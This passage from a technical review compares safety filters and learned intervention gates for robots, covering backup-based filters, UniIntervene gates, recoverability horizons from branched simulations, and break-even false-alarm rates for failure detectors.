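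The outer layer can use a backup-based safety filter, which lets the policy act only if the filter can find a way to keep the robot safe afterward. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs. Two of them test a plan in which the policy acts for a time $T$ and then the backup takes over. The plan is valid if the predicted motion stays safe throughout and ends in a set of states where the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

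- Model predictive shielding tests only one value of $T$, the time until the next check. If the plan is invalid, the backup takes over immediately.
- gatekeeper tests many values of $T$ up to a maximum. The policy continues if any value above zero gives a valid plan, and the filter uses the longest.
- A backup control barrier function corrects the policy's command, like the filter in AlphaAdj, to keep the robot among states from which the backup would work.

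In the second three-state example, model predictive shielding would reject the untrusted controller, because the backup crashes if it takes over after one step. gatekeeper would also test a takeover after two steps, when the system is back at the start, and would let the untrusted controller continue. In the first example, no positive $T$ gives a valid plan, so both filters would correctly keep the backup in control.

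Kim and colleagues measured the difference in two simulations with five runs each. In the first, a robot has to get through a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup drives the robot into a recess in the wall. In the second, a car drives along a clear lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and the backup moves the car to an empty lane farther over.

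| Filter | Policy in control, corridor | Reached the goal, corridor | Policy in control, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two filters, the robot kept retreating into the recess and the car changed lanes unnecessarily. In the corridor, gatekeeper needed 10.9 milliseconds of computing time per decision, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, but testing the values of $T$ in parallel removed the difference.

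These figures come from filters without a learned gate inside, but they indicate how much freedom an outer filter would leave the gate. The gate cannot permit anything the filter blocks, so at best it performs as well as the best safe rule without a filter. In the second three-state example, model predictive shielding would reduce the reward from 10 to 0, and training the gate could not recover the lost reward.

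A learned gate can still help by choosing the backup before the filter requires it. Suppose handing control to the backup for five steps now would avoid a forced takeover of 50 steps later. A filter that intervenes only when safety requires it would not hand over early, but a gate trained on the total reward could learn to do so.

gatekeeper's greater freedom depends on predicting what the policy will do, for up to ten seconds in the corridor. That is feasible for the simple controllers in these simulations but much harder for a VLA model. With a learned gate inside, the filter would have to predict the gate's decisions as well. The Black-Box Simplex design of Mehmood and colleagues needs only the policy's next command. It adds a sequence of backup commands and checks whether the result is safe indefinitely. If so, it stores the new sequence, and if not, it follows the last one that passed.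 As long as the first sequence is safe and the check is correct, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose.

In one F-16 simulation, two of three aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other when the neural networks flew them without the runtime check. With the check and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. The check does not depend on how the policy was trained, so engineers can update the policy or a learned gate without repeating the safety proof.

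The proof depends on the model of the robot and its surroundings. If predictions are uncertain, a filter can limit the probability of harm instead. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) does this for gatekeeper by simulating many possible futures for each takeover time. If the operator accepts a 5% risk and the backup fails 1% of the time, the part of the plan before the backup is established may fail at most $(0.05-0.01)/(1-0.01) \approx 4\%$ of the time. Without a backup of known reliability, the guarantee covers only the simulated period.

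An outer filter cannot respond to a hazard that its sensors miss, so *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safety layers rely on partly independent evidence. If the learned gate and the filter both locate people with the same camera, neither will detect a child outside its view. Giving the filter a separate distance sensor would protect against that failure, whereas further training of the gate could not.

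## Learned choice between acting alone and calling for help

Within an outer filter's limits, a gate must still choose whether the robot acts alone or calls for help. It can learn to predict how well the task will go under each available response, subtract a penalty for assistance, and choose the response with the highest score. Engineers then set the penalties instead of a threshold. Much of the work on these gates concerns robots that are still learning, so help also provides training data.

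### A trigger on stalled progress

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a gate for a robot arm that improves by reinforcement learning while a person stands by to correct it. A network estimates the robot's progress as a value $V_t$, which runs from 0 at the start of a successful execution to 1 at its end. The value often dips briefly when the gripper touches something or adjusts its grasp, so a low value alone does not trigger help. The gate looks at the last eight changes in value, $\Delta V$, and adds up how far they fall short of an expected gain of 0.005 per step:

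$$
R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big).
$$

A second network estimates $R_t$, and a logistic function turns the estimate into a score between 0 and 1. The gate intervenes when the score reaches a fixed threshold of 0.5.

The logistic function equals 0.5 at zero, so the gate acts when the weighted average gain is 0.005 or less, a pace at which the whole task would take at least 200 steps. If the value rises by 0.02 in each of seven steps and then falls by 0.05, the average stays above 0.005 and the gate does not act, but a fall of 0.10 would trigger it. The factor $1-V_t$ is meant to make the gate less sensitive near the end of the task, but it cannot change the sign of $R_t$, so it makes no difference at this threshold unless the network's estimate is wrong.

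When triggered, the gate finds a similar situation in its records, and a recovery policy steers the robot towards a high-value state reached later in that recorded execution. On five real tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 88% of tests, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, a method in which a person decides when to correct the robot. The share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. However, the value estimates and the recovery policy come from earlier recordings and stay the same while the robot's policy improves. *UniIntervene* acknowledges that a poorly calibrated value can trigger recovery too early or too late.

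### Three options and their prices

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, replaced this trigger with a comparison that the gate learns while the policy trains. The gate chooses among three options, each of which controls the robot for several steps:

- The current policy acts for a limited time.
- Trajectory correction steers the gripper to a reachable point on the path of a successful demonstration.
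- CodePolicy, a scripted controller, combines movements, gripper actions and pauses, using the estimated positions of the objects.

The gate can select correction only if there is a suitable point on the path, and it can select the script only if the script finds a feasible plan. A person can also take over for safety at any time, but the gate cannot select this option.

When an option ends after $k$ steps, the gate receives the reward

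$$
R = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_j \;-\; c_{\text{call}} \;-\; c_{\text{dur}}\min\!\left(\frac{k}{K},\,1\right).
$$

Here $r_j$ is the task reward at step $j$, and $\gamma$ again discounts later rewards. The call cost $c_{\text{call}}$ is zero for the policy and has separate values for correction and the script. The duration cost $c_{\text{dur}}$ applies to all three options and stops growing after $K$ steps. Lin and colleagues do not state the costs they used.

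The gate learns $Q(x,\omega)$, the total reward it can expect if it chooses option $\omega$ in situation $x$ and chooses well afterwards. After each option, it moves its estimate towards

$$
y = R + \gamma^{k}\, Q(x',\omega^*),
$$

where $x'$ is the new situation and $\omega^*$ the best option available there. If the task has ended, $y$ is just $R$. The exponent $k$ puts options of different length on the same time scale. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of the next situation counts for 95% after a five-step option but only 61% after a 50-step one. One copy of the network picks $\omega^*$ and another estimates its value, which makes the gate less likely to overrate an option because of a lucky error.

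### One decision in numbers

Suppose the gripper is slightly misaligned with a slot. In this invented example, completing the task earns a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the duration cost is 0.02 for 40 steps and proportionally less for shorter options.

| Option | Steps | Value of the next situation | Call cost | Value of choosing the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.538 |
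| Trajectory correction | 20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.594 |
| Script | 40 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.516 |

The last column for correction is $0.99^{20} \times 0.80 - 0.05 - 0.01 = 0.594$, the highest of the three. The script leaves the robot in the best position, but is slow and expensive.

If both call costs rise by 0.10, the value of correction drops to 0.494 and the gate lets the policy act. Any increase above about 0.057 is enough to change the gate's choice. At the original costs, the gate calls for correction when the situation after the policy's turn would be worth less than 0.66. At the higher costs, this threshold falls to 0.55. The actual shift would differ somewhat because the values of later situations include the costs of later calls.

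A boundary between acting alone and calling for help therefore still exists, but nobody sets it directly. It follows from the costs and from what each option can achieve in that situation, as it does under the rule of intervening whenever the intervention value is positive.

### Why the gate sometimes withholds help

Early in training, the policy nearly always fails, so the gate learns to call for help. The policy then improves by learning from the helpers' actions, but while they are in control, it produces no new outcomes that could correct the gate's old estimate of its ability. This is another case of the missing-outcome problem, and it could keep a capable policy under assistance indefinitely.

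Occasional random choices correct this only slowly. If the gate chose at random in one decision out of ten, with equal chances for the three options, it would pick a policy it otherwise avoided in one decision out of 30. The chance of picking that policy five times in a row would be about one in 24 million, so the gate would rarely get data on how the policy performs over a longer stretch.

Lin and colleagues reserve regular windows in which only the policy may act. The gate learns from these windows as it does from any other turns. The policy passes a window if it completes the task, or if the gripper stays near the demonstrated path and makes a required share of the demonstration's progress. Several passes in a row lengthen the window, while safety problems and large deviations shorten it. A policy that takes a different but equally good route may fail unless it finishes the task within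 the window.

On a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% during training, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33%. Lin and colleagues did not test the gate without the forced windows, so the windows' contribution to these gains is unknown.

### Five tasks on a real arm

The other four tasks were inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The comparison included AutoSERL, which derives its guidance and recovery from a single demonstration.

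| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Each task had three test runs of 20 episodes, so UniIntervene++ succeeded in 269 of 300 episodes and the two best baselines in 251 each. If the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. This interval excludes variation between training runs, which could be considerable. On the whiteboard task, UniIntervene did slightly better, with 54 successes out of 60 compared with 52.

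UniIntervene++ replaced almost all human control with automated help, but the robot received about as much help overall. Automated and human helpers together controlled it in 56.04% of the training steps, slightly more than the 54.03% under human control with HIL-SERL. The new method still greatly reduced the time a person spent in control. In 131 minutes of training on ring transfer, a person was in control for about 24 seconds, compared with about 51 minutes at HIL-SERL's rate. As in the AutoIntervene tests, these times exclude how long the person has to stand by.

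They also leave out the work of preparing the script. Lin and colleagues used ring transfer and towel folding for this test. Without CodePolicy, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks, and without trajectory correction, it was 50% and 47%, respectively. One ring-transfer run shows why the script mattered so much. AutoSERL closed the gripper without catching the ring, returned to the demonstrated path and carried nothing to the target, whereas the script reopened the gripper and tried again.

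The human-control figures for the baselines also call for some caution. UniIntervene's figures for tube insertion and whiteboard wiping, 15.8% and 10.9%, are identical to those in the original UniIntervene paper, but HIL-SERL's figure for whiteboard wiping is 63.11%, compared with 30.5% in that paper. Lin and colleagues may have reused the UniIntervene results and measured HIL-SERL again. In any case, the amount of human control seems to depend heavily on the operator and the set-up.

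An ablation tested whether learning to choose helped by replacing the learned choice with a fixed lottery that picked the policy 30% of the time, correction 50% and the script 20%. The lottery kept the same options and the same forced windows. It reached 75% on ring transfer and 80% on towel folding, compared with 88.33% and 85% for the learned gate. If these figures also come from 60 episodes each, the combined difference is 9 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 19. The lottery also doesn't reduce help as the policy improves, so a simple schedule that raised the policy's share over time would be a harder test for the learned gate.

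Random choice was a much weaker baseline in *SWAP* (2026), where a learned rule repeatedly chooses which of several VLA models controls the robot. Random switching did slightly better than the best single model, probably because it freed the robot when one model got stuck, but the learned rule did 30 points better than random switching.

### Gates that ask a person

Unlike UniIntervene++, some learned gates can decide to call a person. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained such a gate for a robot that explores unfamiliar terrain. The gate chooses between letting the robot continue and sending an alert, after which a person can mark a point for the robot to drive to. During training, the network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention.

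Twenty participants each supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute missions while also checking the labels of detected objects. One mission had no alerts, one used the learned gate, and one used a fixed rule. The fixed rule sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Jiang and colleagues had tuned these thresholds on separate missions. The learned gate sent 10.7 alerts on average, compared with 17.0 for the fixed rule, and the robot explored 678 m² rather than 596 m². Participants also reported a lower workload.

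Much of this advantage may come from better predictions. In simulations with expert-like helpers, the robot explored 199.0 m² with the fixed rule, 218.6 m² with a gate that applied fixed thresholds to the two predictions, and 232.0 m² with the learned gate. Nearly 60% of the gain therefore did not require a learned choice.

Work on VLA models has mostly focused on recognising when the robot needs help. *CollabVLA* (2025) describes a model that outputs, along with its actions, a yes-or-no signal for whether to ask a person for help. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to predict the need for help from the VLA model π0-FAST's uncertainty about each part of its planned action. They compared training on labels from an expert, who marked every step at which the robot's action did not contribute to the task, with training on labels that recorded only whether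 each execution succeeded or failed.

With step labels, the network asked for help at 47% of the steps in failed executions and 4.7% of the steps in successful ones. With outcome labels, it asked at 10.5% and 0.8%. The network therefore caught many more of the bad steps with step labels, but these labels take far longer to produce and led to more unnecessary requests. Neither kind of label shows whether help would have worked.

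*VLAConf* (2026) tested the effect of help in simulation. When confidence in the VLA model π0.5 was low, an expert policy took over once, for up to four action chunks. With a handoff in 10% of 300 executions, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, or about 18 more successes from 30 handoffs. But the test selected that 10% by ranking complete executions by their highest risk score. A live gate would have to decide during the execution and would probably choose less well.

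### Wrong prices

A learned gate can perform badly even when it maximises its reward perfectly, because the reward may set the wrong price on help. *PACT* (2026) trains a robot assistant to decide when to ask its user a question. It earns 1 for correctly staying silent and −1 for wrongly staying silent. A necessary question earns $1-c$ and an unnecessary one $-c$, where $c$ is the cost of asking. If $p$ is the probability that the question is necessary, asking earns $p-c$ on average and staying silent earns $1-2p$, so the assistant should ask when

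$$
p > \frac{1+c}{3}.
$$

Even with no penalty for asking ($c = 0$), the best rule is to stay silent until the probability exceeds one third, because the reward for correct silence discourages asking. An engineer who looked only at $c$ would overestimate how often the assistant will ask.

The reward in the study by Jiang and colleagues has the opposite bias. A step of unaided progress earns 1, while an alert followed by a person's intervention and any progress earns more than 6, even if the robot would have managed without help. Their gate still sent fewer alerts than the fixed rule, but it learned from existing records. A gate that learned by trial and error, with a person always ready to answer, might learn to ask constantly because doing so would earn more reward.

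A reward can omit harm. The published reward for UniIntervene++ has no separate penalty for damage or for a human takeover. Suppose the policy completes a task 90% of the time but damages a part in 5% of attempts, while the script never damages anything and has a net value of 0.85. The gate would choose the policy, because its value is 0.90 when damage isn't counted. If one damaged part were as bad as five failed tasks, the policy's value would be $0.90 - 0.25 = 0.65$, and the gate should choose the script.

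A similar error can occur when engineers train the policy to avoid interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a landing task, where the policy can avoid interventions either by landing well or by never approaching the ground. A falling intervention rate therefore indicates improvement only if the robot still completes its tasks.

### Learning while the policy changes

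Forcing the robot to act unaided exposes it to risks that the gate would otherwise avoid. Lin and colleagues report that human takeovers occurred mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. If each forced trial had a 1% chance of causing damage, 500 trials would cause about five damaging events, however well the gate chose the rest of the time.

However, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that letting a robot explore alone within safety limits was often more effective than frequent human guidance. Its protocol lets a robot that has strayed badly continue until the attempt times out. After five failed attempts in a row, a person demonstrates the whole task. This is reasonable for an arm that misses a bin, as long as a fixed outer limit prevents dangerous movements.

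As the policy learns, the data the gate gathered on earlier versions of it becomes less relevant. Cai and colleagues' method, AIM, can update its score without handing control to the policy. In states where an expert has acted, it compares the expert's action with the one the current policy would take. Training raises the score where the two differ by more than a set amount and keeps it low for the expert's own actions. As the policy becomes more like the expert, the score falls and the robot asks for help less often.

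This works only if the expert's action is a good standard. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed human corrections to real robot arms and found that the corrections were often suboptimal and could diverge from what the policy was learning. A policy that had found a better method than its supervisor's would then keep asking for help.

### Dependence on rescue

A policy that trains under constant protection may never learn to avoid danger on its own. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this with a two-player version of the game Snake. A shield blocked any move whose collision risk exceeded a set limit, unless every move exceeded it. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict shield that allowed a risk of up to 1%.

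| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| The same, with a penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% limit and the penalty | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four policies did about equally well. Without it, the policy trained under the 1% shield won 208 fewer games, while the one trained unprotected won only 43 fewer. Penalising blocked moves helped but did not eliminate the difference. This may be because the penalty applied to moves that might lead to a collision several steps later, which made the actual danger harder to learn.

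Protection during training does not always have this effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents that started with a shield continued to do better after it was removed, because it had helped them reach rare rewards. Removing the shield gradually worked better than switching it off at once. The agents then broke the safety rule less often than those trained without a shield, though they still broke it sometimes.

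A policy's dependence on its safety filter matters less if the filter keeps running after training, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this with a proof that, if a filter prevents every violation and interferes as little as possible, a policy that trains and works with that filter can eventually perform as well as any safe policy.

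A human helper does not meet these conditions. People get distracted, go home and sometimes give bad advice, and a remote helper can lose the connection. If a robot relies on such help, its operator also needs to know how the policy performs when nobody answers. The Snake results show that this cannot be inferred from a high success rate with help, so the operator has to test the policy without help, in a setting where failures do no damage.

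## Measuring whether an intervention helps

In a simulator, engineers can also return to the same moment and try a different response, as Zhang and colleagues did with language agents. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues do the same for simulated robot arms with their framework, RESCUE. A gate's detector computes the score and raises the alarm. RESCUE measures how long a failing run can still be saved, and whether acting on the detector's alarms gives better results than ignoring them.

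### Branching from a saved state

The experiments used two VLA models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. Both attempted household tasks from LIBERO, where a run ends after 220 steps if the robot hasn't succeeded. For the main comparison, each model attempted 481 task variants from LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times and π0.5 failed 55 times. Another 300 runs used OpenVLA-OFT with its actions deliberately disturbed, and 300 more used both models without disturbances. In total, 262 of the 1,562 runs failed.

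The branching procedure has four steps.

1. Run the policy normally and save the complete state of the simulator and the policy at the start of each action chunk. This is every 8 steps for OpenVLA-OFT and every 10 for π0.5.
2. Restore a saved state and let the policy continue, with a little random noise in the arm's movements so that repeated branches differ.
3. Restore the same state again and run a scripted recovery. The arm freezes, lowers and releases the object if it seems to be holding one, backs away and waits. After 20 or 30 steps, the policy resumes.
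4. Repeat each branch four times, or 16 times where the result is close to the cut-off.

A branch gets only the steps that were left in the original run, so a recovery that takes 30 steps leaves the policy 30 fewer. The researchers ran 128,340 branches from 10,083 saved states.

The comparison is valid only if a restored state behaves like the original. In 3,000 test replays, the arm's joints followed the recorded movement exactly. A stricter test showed that some branches with sensor noise had received the wrong camera input, so the researchers corrected the error and reran those branches.

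### The recoverability horizon

Let $Q(s_t,a)$ be the probability that the robot completes the task in the remaining steps if it chooses response $a$ in the state $s_t$ saved at step $t$. The recoverability horizon is the latest saved step at which at least one available response has a success probability of $\theta$ or more:

$$
H = \max\left\{\,t : \max_{a} Q(s_t,a) \ge \theta\,\right\}.
$$

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues mainly used $\theta = 0.5$. Because four branches give only a rough estimate, the researchers required a margin above $\theta$. In effect, three of four branches had to succeed, or 10 of 16. If no saved state passes, the run has no horizon.

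The table shows how many failed runs contained at least one recoverable state under each response.

| Condition | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by scripted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with moderate action noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with strong action noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

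In the first condition, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable when the gate could choose between continuing and scripted recovery, compared with 14 when it could only continue. Without the added noise, continuing succeeded in none of the 61 failures that could be tested, while scripted recovery succeeded in 31, so the gain did not depend on the noise.

In the last two conditions, the script did worse than leaving the policy alone. A policy that fails because of random disturbances can often succeed on another try, while the script takes time and may release a good grasp. Having the script available does no harm if the gate runs it only when it helps, but running it after every alarm would have caused some of these runs to fail.

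The horizon also came early. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the median was step 44 when the policy continued, about 7 steps after the first grasp attempt. When the robot later dropped the object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a detector that triggers only on a visible accident would usually be too late. In the 13 failures that had a horizon both when the policy continued and with scripted recovery, the horizon came a median of 40 steps later with the script. For π0.5, however, the median horizon was earlier with the script, at step 70 instead of step 90.

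Among failures that had both an alarm and a horizon, every detector raised most of its alarms after the horizon when the policy continued. This is weaker evidence against the detectors than it seems, because the horizon comes so early that a randomly timed alarm would also be late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures. An earlier alarm isn't always better. In 8 of 20 failures that the researchers examined with more branches, the chance of a successful scripted recovery did not simply decline over time.

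### Two other deadlines for an alarm

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, define a similar deadline for a gate that repairs the policy's plan. Their gate uses a world model to predict what the camera should record if the planned actions work. When the images differ too much from the prediction, the VLA model rewrites the rest of its action chunk. The irreversibility time is the earliest time after which none of the tested repairs restores success. The model needs three control steps to produce new actions, so if a failure becomes irreversible at step 40, the alarm has to come by step 36.

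Across 1,080 simulated runs with disturbances such as pushes and moved objects, the gate raised a timely alarm in 77.9% of failures, compared with 48.6% for a version whose world model did not receive the planned actions. With a constant threshold, the gate raised 71.5% of alarms in time and had a false-alarm rate of 7.1%, compared with 4.8% for a conformal band. Only the band was conformally calibrated, which may explain part of its advantage.

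Liu and colleagues also restored the state at the first alarm and compared outcomes with and without a repair. One repair rescued 16.9% of the runs that would have failed and ruined 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. The repair therefore raises the success rate if more than $2.8/(16.9+2.8) \approx 14\%$ of these runs would otherwise fail, according to the rule that Vasudev and colleagues derived for language agents. In separate tests without added disturbances, success rose from 61.4% to 68.9%, compared with 64.8% for replanning at regular intervals. These results count completed tasks and do not account for the resources that interventions use, although rewriting a plan uses far fewer than resetting the scene.

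*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that carries objects quickly on a tray and looks for the physical deadline, the last moment at which an emergency stop still keeps the object on the tray. The method replays a failed run with a stop halfway to the fall, then tries a later stop if the object stays on or an earlier one if it falls, halving the remaining interval each time. This search assumes that if a stop works at one moment, every earlier stop would work too. The branching results for scripted recovery show that such an assumption can fail, though it may hold for a simple stop.

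Their detector is designed to warn as late as possible before this deadline, because an unnecessarily early stop wastes working time. An alarm after the deadline counts as false even if the object falls. On 254 real runs, repeatedly divided into training and test sets, 94.4% of the detector's alarms were correct and in time. They came on average 93% of the way to the deadline. If the deadline is 0.8 seconds into the movement, this leaves 0.056 seconds for the gate to compute its score and send the command.

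Shangguan and colleagues also used the risk score to slow the robot gradually. In a single demonstration, a movement planned for 1.2 seconds failed after 0.86 seconds. It succeeded in 1.3 seconds when the speed was adjusted to the risk, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

An alarm before the deadline can still cost more than it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues work this out for stop-and-reset, in which the robot stops, someone resets the scene and the robot starts over. They measure costs in resets and set the cost of each step, $c$, so that a successful run of median length costs 0.1 resets.

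If an attempt is going to fail, someone will have to reset the scene anyway. A correct alarm therefore saves only the steps between the alarm at $t_d$ and the end of the failed attempt at $T_f$:

$$
\text{saving} = c\,(T_f - t_d).
$$

A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt. Let $C$ be the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a gate, including any failures and resets along the way. The false alarm saves the steps from $t_{fa}$, when it occurs, to $T_s$, when the attempt would have succeeded. Its net cost is

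$$
\text{loss} = 1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa}).
$$

Let $p$ be the share of attempts that fail without a gate, $D$ the share of those failures that trigger an alarm, and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The gate breaks even when the average saving per attempt equals the average loss, $pD \times \text{saving} = (1-p)f \times \text{loss}$. Solving for $f$ gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

$$
f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{D\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{1 + C - c\,(T_s-t_{fa})}.
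$$

If the gate's false-alarm rate is higher than $f^*$, it is better never to intervene. The formula uses only failure rates, run lengths and alarm times, which engineers can get from ordinary records of runs with interventions switched off. It applies to fixed thresholds, adaptive thresholds and learned gates, as long as they respond to an alarm by stopping and resetting.

The table gives the values for a simple detector called steps-since-progress, which counts how long the gripper has gone without moving more than 1 cm between action chunks. The researchers set its threshold on separate runs, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate.

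| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, $p$ | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Failures with an alarm, $D$ | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average alarm step in failures, $t_d$ | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| Length of failures, $T_f$ | 220 | 220 |
| Average step of false alarms, $t_{fa}$ | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| Natural length of the successes stopped, $T_s$ | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| Cost without a gate, $C$ | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |
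| Break-even false-alarm rate, $f^*$ | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate, $f$ | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, a successful run of median length takes 97 steps, so $c = 0.1/97 \approx 0.00103$. A correct alarm saves 87 steps, or 0.0897 resets. A false alarm costs $1 + 0.2972 - 0.0558 = 1.2414$ resets. The break-even rate is therefore

$$
f^* = \frac{0.1372}{0.8628}\cdot\frac{0.879 \times 0.0897}{1.2414} \approx 1.01\%.
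$$

In 1,000 attempts, about 137 would fail without a gate, and the detector would catch 121 of them, saving about 11 resets' worth of time. The detector would also stop about 63 of the 863 attempts that would have succeeded, losing about 78 resets' worth of time. The net loss is 67 resets' worth of time, or 0.0835 resets per completed task (95% confidence interval 0.0294 to 0.1392).

### Why even a perfect detector has little room

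On OpenVLA-OFT, a detector that caught every failure at the first step would save all 220 steps with each correct alarm, worth 0.227 resets. A false alarm that saved no time would lose 1.2972 resets, almost six times as much. With successes outnumbering failures by more than six to one, the detector would break even at a false-alarm rate of 2.78%. That rate could be as high as 3.32%, depending on when false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted. For π0.5, the range is 2.02% to 2.39%. Even a detector with ideal timing would therefore lose more than it saved at the common false-alarm target of 5%.

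Vasudev and colleagues found a similar limit for language agents. Even with perfect failure prediction, intervening during a task would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

The result depends on the weight given to time relative to resets. When the researchers counted the time of a typical successful run as 0.5 resets instead of 0.1, the loss for OpenVLA-OFT fell from 0.0835 to 0.0551. By the same formula, steps-since-progress would break even if such a run counted as about 1.3 resets. That weighting could fit long tasks with quick automatic resets, but not tasks where a person has to rearrange the objects.

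### Detection scores and decision value

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested three other kinds of detector. One measured sudden changes in the commanded movements. Another, used only with π0.5, measured how much the policy's actions varied across repeated samples. The third followed *SAFE* in predicting failure from the VLA model's internal activations.

One study compared five common measures of detection and timing with the cost of acting on the alarms. One of them, AUCPDT, comes from *VLA-FAIL*. AUCPDT records when the detector catches each failure, as a fraction of the run, and counts a missed failure as 1. It averages these times over the failures and combines the average with the share of alarms that are correct, across all possible thresholds. A low value means early and accurate detection.

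There were 15 combinations of detector and test condition. A verdict counted as favourable if the 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the better side of the reference value.

| Measure | Favourable verdicts |
|---|---|
| AUROC over the whole run | 15 of 15 |
| AUROC in an early part of the run | 9 of 15 |
| AUROC before step 100 | 11 of 15 |
| AUCPDT | 15 of 15 |
| Alarms before the recoverability horizon | 11 of 15 |
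| Lower cost than never intervening | 0 of 15 |
| Lower cost than random alarms at the same rate | 5 of 15 |

The five detection and timing measures gave 61 favourable verdicts out of 75, but none of the 15 verdicts on intervention showed that a detector was worth acting on. The 75 verdicts overlap because they use related measures and some of the same runs, so 61 out of 75 is not a success rate, but the contrast with 0 out of 15 is still clear. Beating random alarms means little, because a deliberately reversed version of steps-since-progress beat them in all four conditions.

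Part of the disagreement comes from the difference in run length that *SAFE* corrects for. Counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. In an early part of the run, where run length is not available as a clue, the AUROC of steps-since-progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

The *SAFE*-style detector ranked failures well, but its threshold did not transfer to new tasks. With a target of 5%, its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% over three training runs, and acting on its alarms added 0.4988 resets per completed task. The detector based on variation among action samples had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but it still added an estimated 0.0235 resets per completed task because a real detector catches fewer failures than a perfect one and catches them later. A perfect detector could have had the same false-alarm rate without adding resets.

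The 5% target may have been the wrong way to choose the thresholds, so the researchers chose them again to minimise cost, measured in resets, for eight combinations of detector and response. In five of the eight, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on the held-out runs. Only steps-since-progress followed by scripted recovery had a lower estimated cost than never intervening. The difference was 0.0058 resets, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.0204 to an increase of 0.0143.

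Replacing the reset with scripted recovery, without changing the detectors, reduced the overhead of alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. But the results on LIBERO-Plus still did not show that any detector was better than none. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every OpenVLA-OFT run still going at step 168 had an overhead of only 0.0038 resets per completed task, far less than steps-since-progress.

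### When failures are common

The break-even rate rises with the failure rate, because there are more failures to cut short and fewer successes to interrupt. There are about 0.16 failures for each success at a failure rate of 13.72%, and 0.52 at 34%. In the conditions with added action noise, where failures were at least this common, the *SAFE*-style detector needed fewer resets per completed task than never intervening in three of six held-out evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.0431, at a failure rate of 34%. None of these gains appears among the 15 verdicts, probably because the verdicts used wider confidence intervals that allow for similarities between variants of the same task.

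Intervening does not always help, even when failures are common. With the strongest noise, 58% of runs failed, and a detector that caught every failure on time could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% and still help. Steps-since-progress had a false-alarm rate of 9.68% but lost 0.2613 resets per completed task, because it missed some failures and caught others late.

The time limit matters in the same way. Every failure in the study was a time-out at step 220, so no alarm could save more than 220 steps. If failing runs of OpenVLA-OFT could continue for 1,000 steps and nothing else changed, the break-even rate for steps-since-progress would rise from 1.01% to about 9.1%, and acting on its alarms would have a net benefit. These results therefore don't show that a detector is useless for a robot that can stay stuck for several minutes.

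The cost model also assumes that a fresh attempt succeeds at the average rate. On LIBERO-Plus, however, OpenVLA-OFT had a poor chance of success at every saved state in 52 of its 66 failures. If the robot has to repeat the same variant after a reset, it may well fail again, so calling a person could be better than another attempt.

### Adding the cost of harm

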